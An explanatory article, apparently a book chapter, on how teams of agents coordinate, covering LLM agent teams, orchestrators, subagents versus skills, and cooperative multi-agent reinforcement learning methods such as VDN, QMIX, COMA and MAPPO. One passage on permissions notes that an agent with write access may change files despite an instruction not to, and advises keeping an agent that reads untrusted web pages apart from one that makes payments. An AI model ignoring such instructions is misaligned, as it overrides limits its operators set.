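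A self-organised team doesn't have to be slow, and its speed depends partly on how its agents share progress. In Mieczkowski's experiments, every round lasted as long as its slowest reply. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mirhoseini, 2026) describes a system without rounds or a lead agent. Agents take tasks from a queue, publish findings as soon as they have them, and can see what the others are doing. On long programming tasks, the system ran 2.49 times faster in the best case than the software it was built on. It was also faster and more accurate on these tasks than Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with or without their own subagents.

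### Teams of ten to ten thousand

Five agents are too few to show where a large team would start to slow down. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled teams from 10 to 20 agents while keeping the number of rounds the same. Most models completed more tasks in total, but less efficiently. "Pipeline efficiency", which drops when agents fail to process requests and hand in finished tasks in time, fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. These are older models, and their teams had diminishing returns rather than an outright loss.

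According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), Anthropic tested teams of one to 100 Claude Opus 5.5 agents on 24-hour tasks, and scores kept rising with team size, but by less and less. The same paper describes how OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with around ten thousand agents working at once. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so the speedup is unknown.

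If every agent in a team of ten thousand had to coordinate with every other, and p were close to 1, the team would be slower than a single agent once the penalty κ exceeded 0.0001. A team of that size can only be worthwhile if most of its agents can ignore each other most of the time.

### Searching for flaws and building a game

Anthropic ran two experiments that differ in this respect. In the first, described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions. The agents could coordinate on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and real. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code without contact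 with the others.

The coordinating agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinating agents used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents about 310,000, so coordination appears to be about three times as efficient.

Most of this advantage came from where the agents looked. The independent agents had instructions to search each project's core code, and about half of the coordinating agents' findings were elsewhere. If we count only flaws in the core code but still include all 27 million tokens, the coordinating agents used roughly 200,000 tokens per flaw, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' result. A gap of that size is not strong evidence that talking to each other made the agents more efficient, because each method was run only once and the split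 of the findings is approximate.

The coordinating agents were free to move to code where flaws were easier to find, and they built their own tools and began to specialise. Yet they missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so finding as many as possible would take both methods. The choice of model also made a large difference, since coordinating agents running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

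Both methods used many agents, so the experiment measures the benefit of coordination, not of using a team instead of a single agent. It does show why searching for flaws suits a large team. An agent that misses a flaw does not affect the other agents' work, and more agents can search more code, as in Gustafson's version of the speedup. The coordinating agents kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate.

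In the other experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. They again had a forum and their own machines, but they also shared a code repository, so one agent's changes could break another's. To add its changes to the main version, an agent opened a *pull request*, a proposal that somebody had to merge. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that agents merged, and *code sharing*, roughly how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

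| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 | Few, and far fewer in larger groups | Agents worked on the same files |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview | Most | Very little; agents kept to their own files |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Most | More than the others, though still low |

In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they completed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided these conflicts by hardly working together. Separating work is a sensible way to raise the parallelisable fraction, and Mieczkowski and colleagues designed their tasks this way by giving each function its own file. Separation is harder when a new feature requires changes across many files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high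 merge rate with a fair amount of shared work.

The groups merged their code, but each produced a bad game, with a confusing interface and a speed that did not suit human players.

Conflicts are more likely when all the agents run the same model, because they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time each created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, the agents sent it up to 30 automatic requests a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

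Anthropic tried to solve the problem in the game with instructions that prescribed teams for programming, art and testing, and with others that made one agent the chief executive, but neither made much difference. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that a leader did help in one of its settings, where agents with clearly stated priorities had to divide a shared budget. However, those agents worked for different users rather than as a team with a single goal, and dividing a budget requires far fewer decisions than building a game.

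## How work is divided and when specialists beat generalists

A team needs a way to decide which agent does what. A designer can fix the division in advance, the agents can bid for tasks, an orchestrator can assign work during the job, or a division can emerge in training. None of these methods requires specialists, because agents can split a job into equal shares of the same kind of work.

### Fixed roles, bidding and orchestrators

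With fixed roles, one cook always fetches onions and the other always handles bowls and serves. The cooks don't need to negotiate and rarely get in each other's way. But if the onions take 12 steps per soup and the rest takes 8, the second cook is idle a third of the time. Fixed roles can also fail when the task or the partner changes.

Reid Smith described a more flexible method, the *contract net*, in 1980. An agent with work to hand out announces a task, receives bids from other agents, and awards the task to the best bidder. The winner can split its task and announce the parts in the same way.

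Suppose two robots have to deliver two parcels, one each, and bid the minutes they would need:

| | Parcel 1 | Parcel 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot A | 2 | 3 |
| Robot B | 4 | 9 |

If parcel 1 is announced first, robot A wins it with a bid of 2. Robot B then has to take parcel 2, and the total is 11 minutes. The opposite assignment takes 7 minutes. The announcer could have found it by collecting all four bids first, but the number of bids grows with the number of agents times the number of tasks. Bidding also depends on good estimates. A robot can calculate its driving time, but a language model may not be able to predict how well it will do a job. In Claude Code, teammates claim tasks from a shared list without bidding.

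An orchestrator writes the subtasks, so it must also decide what each subagent needs to know. According to Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), many companies give every department its own subagent, and the system ends up copying the organisation chart. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the advice as dividing work by context rather than by subject. Separate lines of research or program components with clean interfaces need little shared information, but subagents for invoices, shipping and returns may all need the details of the same order, and each handover can distort those details.

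### Roles that emerge in training

Designers often give all agents the same neural network, because each agent's experience then improves the behaviour of all of them. The agents can still act differently when their observations differ. In a cooking task, for example, a shared network might learn to send a cook for onions if that cook is the nearer one to them, and for a bowl otherwise. Two cooks in different places would then split the work. Designers can also add an agent's number to its observation, so that the network can learn one behaviour for agent 1 and another for agent 2.

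Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, compared agents with separate networks to agents with a shared one in a task where they had to spread out over several goals. Agents with separate networks did better, but the advantage disappeared as the agents became able to sense each other. With these richer observations, the agents with the shared network also learned to act differently from one another.

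Around 2020, Tonghan Wang and colleagues developed two methods that made roles explicit in training. In the first, ROMA, each agent uses its observations to compute a role, which is a short list of numbers. A second network turns the role into some of the weights the agent uses to judge its actions, so agents with similar roles learn similar behaviour. Extra training terms favour roles that are recognisable from an agent's behaviour and push different roles apart.

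The second method, RODE, groups actions instead. It learns what each action does to the environment, puts actions with similar effects together and treats each group as a role. A selector gives every agent a role for several steps at a time, and the agent chooses only among the actions in that group. If 30 actions fall into three groups of ten, an agent chooses among ten actions at each step instead of 30.

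Amir and colleagues point out that methods promoting diversity assume it is useful for the task. To test that assumption, researchers need to measure diversity and compare it with the reward.

### Measuring how much agents differ

One measure is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD), which compares how often two agents perform each action. If P₁(a) and P₂(a) are the shares of action a in each agent's total, and M(a) is the average of the two, then

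JSD = ½ Σ P₁(a) log₂[P₁(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ P₂(a) log₂[P₂(a)/M(a)]

The JSD is 0 if both agents perform the same actions in the same proportions and 1 if they share no actions. Suppose a kitchen has two kinds of work, and one cook splits their actions 75% to 25% between them while the other does the reverse. Their JSD is only 0.19. It reaches 0.5 when each cook does about 89% of their actions in one kind of work and 11% in the other, still in opposite directions.

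*System Neural Diversity*, by Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, instead compares the agents' policies. It measures how differently two agents would act on the same observations and averages the result over all pairs. The two measures can disagree. If two cooks run the same network but a counter separates them, one may handle only onions and the other only bowls. Their JSD is then 1, but their neural diversity is 0 because their policies are identical.

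### Rewards that favour diversity

Amir and colleagues asked which team rewards make it worthwhile for agents to differ. In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner function T turns the efforts on a task into a score for that task, and an outer function U combines the scores into the team's reward:

R = U(T(efforts on task 1), …, T(efforts on task M))

The *heterogeneity gain* is the best reward when agents may divide their effort differently from one another, minus the best reward when all must divide it the same way. It cannot be negative, because agents that are free to differ can also act alike.

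Take two agents searching for two lost objects. One searcher is enough for each object, so an object's score, T, is the larger of the two agents' efforts on it. The team needs both objects, so the reward, U, is the smaller of the two scores. If each agent searches for a different object, the reward is 1. If both agents divide their effort equally, both scores are 0.5 and the reward is 0.5, so the gain is 0.5. If agents can't split their effort, identical agents both search for the same object, so their reward is 0 and the gain is 1.

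With two agents and two tasks, the formulas of Amir and colleagues give these gains, first for effort that agents can split and then for effort they can't:

| | T = smallest effort | T = average effort | T = largest effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U = smallest score | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 1 |
| U = average score | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| U = largest score | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

How much a team gains from diversity depends on how the functions T and U respond to inequality. A function is *Schur-convex* if it rises when the same total is spread less evenly, and *Schur-concave* if it rises when the total is spread more evenly. Diversity helps most when T is Schur-convex and U is Schur-concave, which means that one fully committed agent does more for a task than two half-committed ones, and neglecting any task hurts the team's result. If T is Schur-concave and agents can split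 their effort, the gain is always zero. This is the case when two agents lift a table, because the weaker lifter sets the limit.

Amir and colleagues trained four agents on a one-step game with four tasks, and the gains from diversity matched the formulas. They then used the same rewards in a navigation task, a game of tag and a football drill, and the theory still predicted well where diversity would help. Some gains in the navigation task were negative. The best diverse team can never be worse than the best uniform one, so the agents with separate networks had presumably learned less well.

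The theory supports permanent specialists less than it may seem to, because it counts agents as uniform only if they all divide their effort in the same way at the same moment. Two generalist cooks who each make a whole soup would count as diverse if they were at different stages. Amir and colleagues also leave open how the shape of the reward interacts with features of the environment, such as the number of pots in a kitchen.

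### When specialists win in a kitchen

In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that specialists do better than generalists when the environment prevents agents from doing the same work side by side. In a kitchen with enough pots and space, two generalists can each make their own soups without waiting for each other. If there is only one pot, the second generalist often has to wait and would be more useful fetching bowls.

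Their formula adapts Amdahl's law. Let f(i) be the share of the total time that subtask i takes, and Bᵢ the number of agents that can do it at once. The speedup of the subtask from adding an Nth agent is

s(i) = min(N, Bᵢ) / min(N − 1, Bᵢ)

and the speedup of the whole task, which they call its *parallelizability*, is

S = 1 / Σ [f(i) / s(i)]

Consider a soup with one onion. Suppose that carrying the onion to the pot takes 4 steps, cooking takes 10, fetching a bowl takes 3 and serving takes 3. The shares are then 0.2, 0.5, 0.15 and 0.15. With one pot and plenty of room, a second cook doubles the speed of everything except cooking:

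S = 1 / (0.2/2 + 0.5/1 + 0.15/2 + 0.15/2) = 1 / 0.75 = 1.33

A second pot raises S to 2, so two generalists should do well. If there is one pot and it can be reached only through a passage with room for one cook, no subtask gets faster, so S is 1 and specialists should have the advantage.

The formula estimates only what a second generalist would add, not how fast a pair of specialists would be, so it gives no value of S at which specialists provably outperform generalists. It also treats the subtasks as a strict sequence, although a cook can fetch a bowl while the soup is cooking. Its treatment of narrow passages is also unclear. Mieczkowski and colleagues measure congestion with a score that rises as a passage becomes more of a bottleneck, but their formula uses that score as a capacity, which should fall as the bottleneck worsens.

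They tested the prediction in Overcooked by training pairs of agents and using Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) to measure how much the two cooks differed in their high-level actions, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup. They counted a pair as specialists if its JSD was at least 0.5.

In the first experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues trained five pairs in each of 3,200 kitchens with different layouts, equipment and recipes, then analysed the pair with the highest reward in each kitchen. About 75% of these pairs were specialists. Average JSD was 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two. It also rose from 0.61 in the least congested layouts to 0.86 in the most congested. Extra bowls or serving stations made no significant difference. Across all kitchens, the correlation between S and JSD was −0.49.

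A statistical model that used S to predict whether a pair would specialise was right 74% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed "specialist". S was still informative, since 93% of the pairs the model classed as specialists actually were. The equivalent figure for generalists was only 46%.

Larger kitchens also had more specialists, so the second experiment kept every kitchen at 5 × 5 tiles. The share of specialists fell to 58%, and the correlation strengthened to −0.67. The prediction was now right for 91% of the kitchens held back for testing, but this is an imprecise estimate because the reported figures match 10 correct out of only 11 test cases.

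In the third experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues added empty space to a kitchen without changing the best way to cook. When the cooks could walk into the new space, the results were as follows:

| Recipe | Kitchen | Average JSD | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One onion | Smallest | 0.75 | 24.8 |
| One onion | Largest | 1.00 | 24.3 |
| Three onions | Smallest | 0.31 | 13.7 |
| Three onions | Largest | 0.75 | 6.7 |

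For the three-onion soup, teams of generalists performed best, yet training in larger kitchens produced more specialists and lower rewards. Specialists probably emerged because they have less to learn. A cook that only carries onions can ignore most of the kitchen, and once its partner relies on it, neither cook gains by changing its behaviour alone. Rewards also fell partly because the cooks never learned to do anything useful in two of the ten runs in the largest kitchen. For the one-onion soup, complete specialisation barely reduced the reward.

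The paper's main text extends the finding to kitchens where the cooks could not enter the added space, but its appendix shows that specialisation did not rise significantly in those kitchens with either recipe.

The drift towards specialists also makes the first two experiments harder to interpret, because they show which kind of team training produces, and that is sometimes the worse kind. A direct test would put both kinds of team in each kitchen and compare their rewards. There is therefore good evidence that bottlenecks encourage specialisation, but weaker evidence that specialists earn more reward whenever S is low.

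### Turning a team into one agent with skills

Language-model specialists are often the same model with different instructions, so one agent could hold all of those instructions and use each when needed. In Claude Code, for example, a *skill* is a file of instructions whose full text enters the context only when the agent uses it (Anthropic, *Extend Claude with skills*).

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, describes how to convert a team into an agent of this kind:

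1. Break each agent's role description into separate abilities, such as reviewing code.
2. Decide whether each ability needs an outside tool or only instructions.
3. Write the order of work into the skills, so that the output of one fits the input of the next.

Converting a team into a single agent preserves what the team does only if the agents can work one after another, share their entire history and run on the same model. It fails if agents need private information or must produce independent attempts.

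Li converted three small teams running GPT-4o-mini into single agents that did all the steps in one call. One team decomposed, solved and checked school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Another wrote, criticised and repaired programs (HumanEval), and a team of four answered questions that required several facts (HotpotQA).

| Test | Accuracy, team → one agent | Tokens | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
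| GSM8K | 94% → 92% | 1,407 → 616 | 10.6 → 7.5 s |
| HumanEval | 100% → 100% | 1,400 → 749 | 7.2 → 3.0 s |
| HotpotQA | 84% → 88% | 4,359 → 1,816 | 11.7 → 4.6 s |

On average, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens and took half the time. It saved tokens by not rereading the same material at every handover, and time mainly by making one call to the model instead of three or four. Li checked only whether the programs had valid syntax, so the programming result is weak evidence of their quality. These teams were also easy to replace because their members shared everything they wrote, and so had none of the benefits of separate contexts.

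With three or four skills in a fixed order, the agent hardly had to choose between them. Li studied that choice separately, using artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini saw short descriptions and had to pick the right skill for each request. Both were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li fitted the curve

accuracy = α / (1 + (n/K)^γ)

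where n is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, K is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. K was 92 for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. Li calls the drop a phase transition, but the fitted curve is fairly smooth. For GPT-4o-mini it gives about 90% at 20 skills, 72% at 50 and 48% at 92.

Similar skills caused many of the mistakes. With 20 clearly different skills, neither model made any. When half of the 20 were similar to one another, such as "compute average" and "calculate sum", accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Longer instructions did not clearly affect accuracy.

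In libraries of 60 or more skills, choosing a group first and then a skill within it raised accuracy from about 45% to around 84% for GPT-4o-mini and from 63% to 72% for GPT-4o. Some of the errors were debatable, because the groups contained near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total" and only one counted as correct.

The exact limits probably don't apply to current models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. A large team does not avoid the problem, because an orchestrator choosing among 100 subagents from short descriptions faces the same choice as an agent choosing among 100 skills. Li suggests that teams with specialised routers may work better for very large libraries, but did not test one.

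### Folding subagents into the main agent

In October 2026, Anthropic advised companies to consider moving the work of many subagents into the main agent's loop. In its comparisons at several companies, a single agent with skills often gave better results than either a team of subagents or one agent with an enormous prompt, and often at lower cost. One customer's system ran about twice as fast without its team of subagents. Another customer had about a dozen specialist agents answering the public and struggled to keep their tone consistent.

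Anthropic argues that shopping suits a single agent, as reported in 智东西's *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent* (2026), because the cart, budget, customer preferences and order status all belong to one conversation. Passing them between agents uses tokens, takes time and loses details.

The advice comes with reservations. Anthropic still recommends subagents in these cases:

- The single agent gets measurably worse as its context fills up.
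- Several tasks can run in parallel, each in a fresh context that nobody needs afterwards.
- The agent picks the wrong tools, or its instructions contradict each other.

Merging subagents into one agent can also break something that worked. Cornelißen describes a customer-support agent that became faster after the merger but began to answer a question about a delivery date without the lookup that the shipping specialist had performed. Anthropic therefore recommends starting with about ten test tasks whose correct results are known, merging one subagent at a time and running each task more than once. In one example, a fault appeared in only one of two runs.

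The evidence behind the advice is thin. Anthropic does not name the customers, and the article promotes its own migration tools, as Cornelißen notes. But Anthropic sells the tokens that teams use, so advice to use fewer agents does not obviously serve its interests.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) reports broadly similar results from an independent comparison in which agents built whole programs from specifications. On randomly chosen tasks, parallel subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks, but a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol could achieve most of it when given one extra sentence telling it to examine a working reference program first. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, single agents checked their own work more, and the advantage of subagents shrank.

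### When specialists should stay separate

A separate context is useful when a side task produces a lot of text that the main task doesn't need. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of finding out how an existing service handles logins while building a new feature. But on long jobs, a single agent can clear its own context. In Zhang's extended runs, single agents that periodically started a new conversation made faster early progress than those that continued the same one.

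Checking is harder to combine with other work in a single agent, because an agent that reviews its own program has already read its reasons for writing it that way. A separate reviewer can see only the program and the requirements.

Having too many tools for one agent is a weaker reason to divide work among specialists. Cornelißen reports Anthropic's finding that tool choice gets worse once the prompt contains 30 to 50 tool definitions. A single agent can solve this by loading tools only when it searches for them, as long as the search finds the right ones.

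Permissions are a stronger reason to use separate agents. According to Anthropic's documentation, each subagent in Claude Code has its own tool access and permissions. A skill can include an instruction not to change any files, but an agent with write access may change them anyway, while a subagent without write access can't. A company therefore has good reason to keep an agent that reads untrusted web pages separate from the agent that can make payments.

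Specialists that run on different models also need separate calls. In October 2025, Claude Code used Sonnet 4.5 by default and the smaller Haiku 4.5 for a subagent that explored code, according to a statement that Willison reproduces. Exploring code involves a lot of reading, so a faster model can save time there even if it would be a poor choice for writing the final program.

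## How agents learn to act together from a shared reward

When the agents are small neural networks, nobody assigns them jobs. They have to learn to divide the work by trial and error, and their only feedback is one score for the whole team.

### Changing teammates and a single score

An agent that learns alone usually faces an environment with fixed rules. In a team, each agent's environment includes its teammates, whose behaviour changes as they learn. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*. For example, a cook may learn that fetching bowls is pointless because the other cook never fills the pot, but this stops being true once the other cook starts filling it. The proof that Q-learning finds the right values assumes a fixed environment, so it does not cover agents that learn at the same time.

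The shared score adds the problem of *credit assignment*, working out how much each agent contributed to the reward. If one cook serves a soup while the other walks in circles, both receive the same points, so training can reinforce the walking as well as the serving. Larger teams make this worse. If the contributions of ten agents vary independently and by the same amount, each agent's work explains only a tenth of the variance in the score it learns from.

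A shared reward can also discourage a team's weaker members from learning. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. Their example is two footballers, one of whom has become the better scorer. The other's shots usually turn out worse for the team, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

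### The climbing game

Learning can go wrong even when nothing is hidden and each game lasts a single step. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, had two agents repeatedly play what they called the climbing game. Agent A picks a row, agent B picks a column at the same moment, and both receive the number where they meet:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
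| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11. At first, however, each agent's partner acts more or less at random, so Agent A earns on average −6.3 from A1, −5.7 from A2 and 1.7 from A3. Agent B earns −6.3 from B1, −7.7 from B2 and 3.7 from B3. Both agents therefore come to prefer their third action, and they earn 5 when they both choose it.

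They don't stay there, because they still try other actions now and then:

1. Agent A discovers that A2 pays 6 while B keeps playing B3, and switches.
2. Agent B discovers that B2 now pays 7, and switches too.
3. Neither can gain by changing its action alone, so they stay at 7.

A combination of actions is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent can improve the reward by changing only its own action. The pairs worth 7 and 11 are both Nash equilibria, but the agents can move from 7 to 11 only by switching together, because if either switches first, the reward drops to −30. If agent B plays only B1 and B2, A1 is agent A's best choice only when B plays B1 more than 73% of the time.

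The game also shows non-stationarity. Although the payoffs never change, A2 is worth −5.7 against a random partner, 6 against B3 and 7 against B2.

The underlying error is *relative overgeneralisation*. An agent judges an action by its average result over whatever its partner does, so it avoids one that would be excellent with the right partner action. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that watched each other and learned a separate value for every pair of actions. Such an agent may have learned that a reward of 11 is available, but it still weights each pair's value by how often its partner has chosen the action that pair requires. These agents did little better than agents that ignored their partners. Claus and Boutilier prove that, under certain conditions, both kinds of agent reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. One condition is that the agents explore less over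 time, which also makes each switch to a better pair slower.

One remedy is to make each agent optimistic, so that it values an action by the best result it could bring. Both agents then choose their first action and earn 11. But optimistic agents do badly in another of Claus and Boutilier's games, where two pairs of actions are equally good and choosing actions from different pairs brings a penalty. In that game, agents that combined optimism with beliefs about their partner reached one of the best pairs.

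*Hysteretic Q-learning*, a method from 2007, is a milder form of optimism. It raises its estimate of an action's value at the full learning rate when a result is better than expected and lowers it at a smaller rate when the result is worse, according to *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020). When rewards are random, an optimistic agent can mistake a lucky result for evidence of a good action.

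### Training together and acting separately

The simplest way for a team to learn is *independent learning*, in which every agent treats its teammates as part of the environment. With Q-learning, agent i uses the same update rule as a single cook, but with the team's reward. It learns values Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for its own history hᵢ and action aᵢ, and needs no information about the other agents during or after training.

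A *joint learner* instead trains a central controller, which learns one value for each joint action. This removes non-stationarity because the environment contains no other learners, but the agents have to share all their observations for as long as they operate.

Many methods combine the two approaches in *centralised training, decentralised execution*. Training usually happens in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's action. Each policy receives only its own agent's history as input, so after training the agents can act without the extra information and without sending each other messages. These methods lose their advantage where no simulator or laboratory can supply the extra information.

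### Splitting up the team's value

Sunehag and colleagues' *value-decomposition network* (VDN) gives each agent its own value function and assumes that the team's value is their sum:

Q_team = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Training works as follows:

1. Each agent's network gives a value for the action that the agent took.
2. The algorithm adds up these values to predict the team's return.
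3. It compares the prediction with the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next actions.
4. It passes the error back through the sum and adjusts every agent's network.

An agent does not need to be told its share of the reward. In one of Sunehag's tasks, two agents fetched and returned objects for a shared reward. One agent's learned value rose sharply just before that agent delivered something, while the other's did not. The sum of the agents' values is largest when each value is largest, so each agent can pick its own best action without consulting the others.

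But a sum cannot represent how the value of one agent's action depends on what another agent does. If the agents in the climbing game try all nine pairs of actions equally often, the sum that best fits the payoffs assigns a value of −9.2 to the pair worth 11 and 8.8 to the pair worth 5.

QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues first published in 2018, replaces the sum with a more flexible function:

Q_team = f(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_team/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

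s is the full state. The condition on the right makes f *monotonic*, meaning that when one agent's value rises, the team's value never falls. Each agent can therefore find its part of the best joint action alone, as in VDN. A *mixing network* with no negative weights computes f. Other networks produce those weights from s, so the way f combines the agents' values can change with the state. The agents do not need these extra networks after training.

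Rashid and colleagues compared VDN and QMIX on a two-step game. In the first step, one agent chooses which of two games the team will play in the second. In the safe game, every combination of actions gives the team a reward of 7. In the riskier game, the reward is 8 if both agents choose action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. VDN estimated the highest reward in the riskier game at 6.51, so its agents chose the safe game and received 7. QMIX correctly estimated it at 8, and its agents chose the riskier game and received 8.

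QMIX cannot represent a task in which the ranking of one agent's actions depends on what its teammates do at the same time. In the climbing game, A1 is agent A's best action against B1 and its worst against B2, and no monotonic function can produce both rankings. QMIX can still choose the best actions in some of these tasks. In a game that pays 8 if both agents choose B, 2 if both choose A and 1 if they differ, it gets some of the values wrong but still chooses B for both agents.

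### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Policy gradient methods often use two networks. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates returns to help train it. The *advantage* measures how much better an action was than expected, and training makes the actor more likely to choose actions with a positive advantage.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, use the critic to work out each agent's credit. Their method, COMA, asks what the team could have expected if one agent had chosen differently and everyone else had acted the same. Agent i's advantage is

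Aᵢ(s, **a**) = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (**a**₋ᵢ, a′))

where **a** is the joint action, **a**₋ᵢ is the other agents' part of it, and πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) is the probability that agent i chooses a′. The sum runs over all the actions agent i could have taken.

Suppose the team's expected return is 20 if the first cook serves a soup now and 0 otherwise, whatever the second cook does. The first cook serves with probability 0.25, so the average return over its actions is 5, and serving has an advantage of 15. When the first cook serves, every action by the second cook gives 20, so the second cook's average is also 20 and it no longer gets any credit for walking in circles, which has an advantage of 0.

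An older method, *difference rewards*, compares the team's reward with what it would have been if the agent had taken some default action. This usually requires rerunning the simulation for each agent, and someone has to choose the default. COMA's critic instead takes the other agents' actions as input and estimates a value for each action the agent could take. A cook with six actions therefore needs six outputs, however many cooks there are.

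### A shared critic

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) is a policy gradient method that limits how far a policy can move in one round of training. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A is the advantage and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and an action turned out well, the formula rewards making it up to 20% more likely, but no more than that until the agents have collected new experience.

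Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, distinguish two versions for teams. In *independent PPO* (IPPO), the critic sees only what the agent itself sees. In *multi-agent PPO* (MAPPO), the critic also receives information about the whole situation. In its simplest form, the advantage is

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the critic's estimate of the return from state s. If all agents share this critic and it receives only the global state, they all get the same advantage at each step. Foerster and colleagues had called this a naive use of a central critic, because it doesn't separate one agent's contribution from another's.

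The methods differ in what they need during training. In use, only the joint learner needs more than an agent's own history:

| Method | Needed in training, besides the team's reward | Needed in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent learning, including IPPO | Own history | Own history |
| VDN | All agents' histories and actions | Own history |
| QMIX | All agents' histories and actions, full state | Own history |
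| COMA | All agents' actions, full state or all histories | Own history |
| MAPPO | Full state or all observations | Own history |
| Joint learner | All agents' histories and actions | All histories, and a link to every agent |

A central critic does not solve the climbing game. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, on average, it changes the policies in this game in the same way as separate critics do. The critic may correctly estimate the reward for the pair A1 and B1 as 11, but each agent still has to choose its action without seeing its partner's.

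### Joint learners in practice

The best possible central controller can always match a team, but a controller that has to learn may do much worse. Sunehag and colleagues tested this in 2017 on seven tasks in small mazes, with two agents and ten training runs per method. A joint learner controlling both agents and a pair of independent learners both did far worse than agents trained with value-decomposition networks (VDN).

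The number of joint actions is unlikely to fully explain why the joint learner did worse than separate agents with VDN, since two agents with eight actions each have only 64 pairs of actions. Sunehag and colleagues describe a case in which the joint learner ended up with one active agent and one lazy one. A central network that used value decomposition did better than the ordinary joint learner, but still worse than the separate agents. Learning is probably easier for the separate agents because each learns values only for what it can see itself.

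The number of joint actions becomes a problem with more agents. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that a joint network could not learn the values of a larger climbing game in the training time available.

These experiments used small networks and little computation, so they do not show that joint learners fail in general. AlphaStar, a central controller, surpassed professional StarCraft players. Yu, Velu and colleagues note that such projects used tens of thousands of processor cores and hundreds of graphics chips, while they ran their own experiments on a desktop machine with one graphics card.

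### The StarCraft benchmark

The *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC) is a set of battles between two small armies. In one army, a separate learning agent controls each unit and sees only that unit's surroundings. The game's built-in program controls the other army. Rashid and colleagues used 14 battles with up to 27 agents and measured the share of 32 test games that the team won.

Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX had the highest average win rate of the methods they compared. COMA did significantly worse than VDN and even independent Q-learning. They took this as a sign that policy gradient methods use experience less efficiently, since COMA learns only from recent games while Q-learning can reuse old ones.

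Results with PPO soon cast doubt on that explanation, because PPO does not reuse old games either. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that independent PPO (IPPO) beat QMIX on several of the hardest maps. It also beat an early version of MAPPO. A year later, Yu, Velu and colleagues tuned MAPPO and IPPO and tested them on 23 maps. The two performed about equally well, and on most maps they did at least as well as QMIX.

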